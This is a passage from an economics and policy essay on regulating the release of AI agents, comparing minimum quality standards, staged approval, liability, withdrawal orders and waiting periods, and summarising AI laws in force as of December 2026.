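A standard that prevents deployment until year 4 also makes it possible to avoid the race. An airline that deployed first in year 4 would earn $43.7 million, slightly less than the $43.8 million it would earn if both waited until year 7.5. Waiting together therefore becomes an equilibrium. Racing in year 4 is still an equilibrium too, so each airline has to trust the other to wait.

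A standard can do more in the testing race. Suppose the law requires 4.4 months of testing, the period that maximizes the two airlines' joint profit. If failures are public, the share of bad agents that reach passengers falls from 25% to 1.2%, the same as if the airlines cooperated. If failures are secret, each airline relies on its own tests and 21% of bad agents still reach passengers. Most of the benefit comes from publishing failures, which achieved nothing in this race until the standard stopped the airlines from responding by launching sooner.

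Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, compares a minimum quality standard with a tax equal to the harm a product does. Two developers improve their products over time, and the first to launch takes a larger share of the market. In Qi's numerical example, that share is 70%. With neither policy, the developers launch at time 0.38, when quality has reached 32% of its maximum. The best time for society is 2.64, when quality is 93%. The tax delays the launch only to 0.78, because launching first still brings a larger share. A minimum standard of 93% delays it to 2.64.

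A regulator setting such a standard has to know the right level and be able to measure it. Measuring a refund agent's reliability would take thousands of realistic trials. Qi notes that European bodies have repeatedly been late in writing technical standards for AI, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may act only as a delay. Firms may also launch first in countries without such a standard.

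A standard can also delay agents that should be in use. In the race between two vendors, a rule requiring both to test for a period prevents a costly rush if the tests are perfect. But if the tests miss some unsafe agents and the risk is low, the vendors' best joint choice is to launch early, which the rule would prevent. Choi and colleagues suggest direct rules based on risk for cases where fear of missing out keeps driving firms to launch early and a government cannot remove the first-mover advantage.

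### Approval in stages

A regulator can learn more about an agent by letting a few people use it than by keeping it off the market. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage approval process. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows a full launch at once. Otherwise it permits a trial with a limited number of users, then either approves a full launch or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

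Suppose 100,000 passengers could use an agent. While nobody knows whether it is safe, each user adds an expected loss of $20 to society. Finding out before a full launch would be worth $10 per passenger, or $1 million in total. A trial with 50,000 users is certain to show whether the agent is safe, and a trial with *n* users does so with probability √(*n*/50,000). The best trial for society then has 12,500 users. It causes $250,000 in expected harm and has a 50% chance of producing the $1 million answer. A developer that bore only half of the harm but valued the answer just as highly would run the trial on 50,000 people.

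The limit on users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. A tax would have to be higher for developers that underestimate the risk, so developers would pretend to be more worried than they are. Under a limit, any developer more optimistic than the regulator runs the largest trial allowed. The limit also works on a developer too poor to pay damages.

Guerreiro and colleagues point to existing examples. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator began letting firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted similar schemes. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the model's risks, which is close to a voluntary version of the first stage.

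They model a single developer and evaluate the outcome using the regulator's beliefs, which could be wrong. Rivals might rush their agents into the trial if the first to enter were also the first to win approval. A regulator could remove that advantage by deciding on all the agents in a trial on the same day.

Withdrawal must also be practical. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities that are costly to undo but whose effects become clear only once they are under way. It identifies conditions under which a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

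In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) compare three forms of regulation, namely approval, liability and the power to order withdrawal. In their model, a firm can pay for tests before launch, and more evidence arrives afterward. Without any of these rules, the firm would launch immediately and never withdraw.

Liability and withdrawal orders affect testing differently, even if both take the product off the market at the same point. Liability makes the firm pay for harm done before that point, which reduces the value of launching, so the firm gives up on testing more easily. A firm that faces only a withdrawal order keeps the profits it made before the order. If testing is cheap, it tests longer before launching than it would under liability, because a product backed by stronger evidence is likely to stay on sale longer.

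Approval also has a drawback, because the firm still decides whether to keep testing and may abandon a good product if the regulator demands too much evidence. Henry and colleagues conclude that when a good product would bring the public large benefits that the firm cannot charge for, approval should be lenient and courts should not impose liability as well. When those benefits are small, the regulator can insist on the ideal amount of evidence, and liability helps discourage tests of unpromising products.

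Henry and colleagues see roughly this pattern in practice. Drug companies face long trials but few successful lawsuits, while makers of ordinary goods face little prior approval and more liability. A refund agent seems closer to an ordinary product, and an agent that manages patients' medicines closer to a drug. The firm in their model has no rival either, so their case for leniency does not account for a competitor that would use a low standard to launch first.

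### Whether waiting periods lower quality

A waiting period requires a firm to announce that its product is finished and then wait a fixed time before releasing it. In Qi's model, a developer must stop improving its product when it announces it, much as a drug company cannot change a drug while a regulator reviews it. Qi concludes that developers will announce earlier by exactly the length of the waiting period, and so launch a worse product on the same date as before.

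This conclusion does not follow from the model's assumptions. If a developer announces at time *a* and must then wait for a period Δ, its profit is

e^(−*r*(*a*+Δ)) × *v*(*q*(*a*)) × *s*

where *r* is the discount rate, *q*(*a*) is the quality at the announcement, *v* is what a product of that quality is worth, and *s* is the developer's share of the market. The waiting period multiplies the profit from every possible announcement date by the same amount, e^(−*r*Δ), whether the developer leads or follows. It therefore cannot change which date is best. Developers should announce on the date when they would otherwise have launched, *t*\*, and launch at *t*\* + Δ with the same quality as before.

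In the proof, Qi divides out the common factor and arrives at the original condition for the race date, which means that the announcement comes at *t*\*. Qi then states, without further argument, that it comes at *t*\* − Δ.

Qi's numerical example confirms the error. Without a waiting period, the developers launch at 0.38. With a waiting period half that long, Qi has them announce at 0.19. If the whole market for a perfect product is worth $100 million, a developer would earn $11.8 million by announcing first at 0.19 and $21.1 million by letting its rival lead. Neither would therefore announce that early. Leading and following are equally profitable at 0.38, as they are without the rule.

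Qi calculates that the waiting period lowers social welfare from −0.59 to −1.14. With the correct announcement date, welfare instead rises slightly, to −0.58. The product in this example does more harm than good when developers rush it out, so a later release is better.

Qi also suggests that a waiting period would raise quality if developers could keep improving their products during it, but this is true only if the period is longer than *t*\*. Under a shorter one, a developer could announce early, keep working, and launch on the original date with the original quality. A longer one would raise quality because it would work like a ban on launching before the period ended.

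Qi's prediction could still come true if the rule did not cover everyone. If a European vendor had to freeze its agent for three months and an American rival did not, the European vendor would have to finish three months earlier to launch on the same day. Qi says the prediction might hold in China, where companies must submit generative AI services for review before releasing them. By October 2025 the authorities had approved thousands of filings, but Qi has no data on whether the review made the services worse.

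A waiting period that covers every competitor delays both the benefits and the errors of AI agents. It improves the agents that reach customers only if someone tests them during the wait and can block the release of unreliable ones.

### The law in December 2026

Recent laws rely more on disclosure than on minimum standards. The American measures in the table apply to the developers of the most capable AI models, not to the firms that deploy agents.

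| Measure | Who must comply | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
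| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | By December 31, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Providers and deployers | Tell people when they are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Providers and deployers | Risk management, data governance, human oversight | Mostly December 2, 2027 |

None of the four American measures sets a minimum reliability for an airline's refund agent. Qi points out that California's law requires disclosure, not quality tests. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its law, according to the payments news site The Paypers. That is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent audits of large developers.

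Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies in the White House Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. But a company can leave a voluntary accord, and an audit of its internal controls may not show whether an agent can handle refunds.

The EU's AI Act applies to deployers. Its strictest duties cover eight sensitive areas, such as hiring and access to credit. They would cover an agent that screened an airline's job applicants, but normally not one that handled its refunds. A firm also takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it sells another company's system under its own name, substantially modifies it, or puts it to a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

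The EU has postponed these duties. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 regulation moved the date for most high-risk systems back 16 months, and the date for the rest to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also shows the act taking full effect in 2028. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay, though they have had to tell customers about chatbots since August 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave more time, because the act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

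A known start date can encourage firms to rush. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act generally exempted high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changed significantly. If the exemption carries over to the new start date, a vendor that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 will avoid duties that a vendor launching a month later must meet. Regulators could prevent this by giving existing systems a fixed period in which to comply.

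There is little evidence yet on whether any of these measures delays deployment, and most of the duties have not taken effect. California's law has been in force for 11 months, but it does not require developers to meet a minimum level of reliability before launch, so its record is not evidence of what such a requirement would do.
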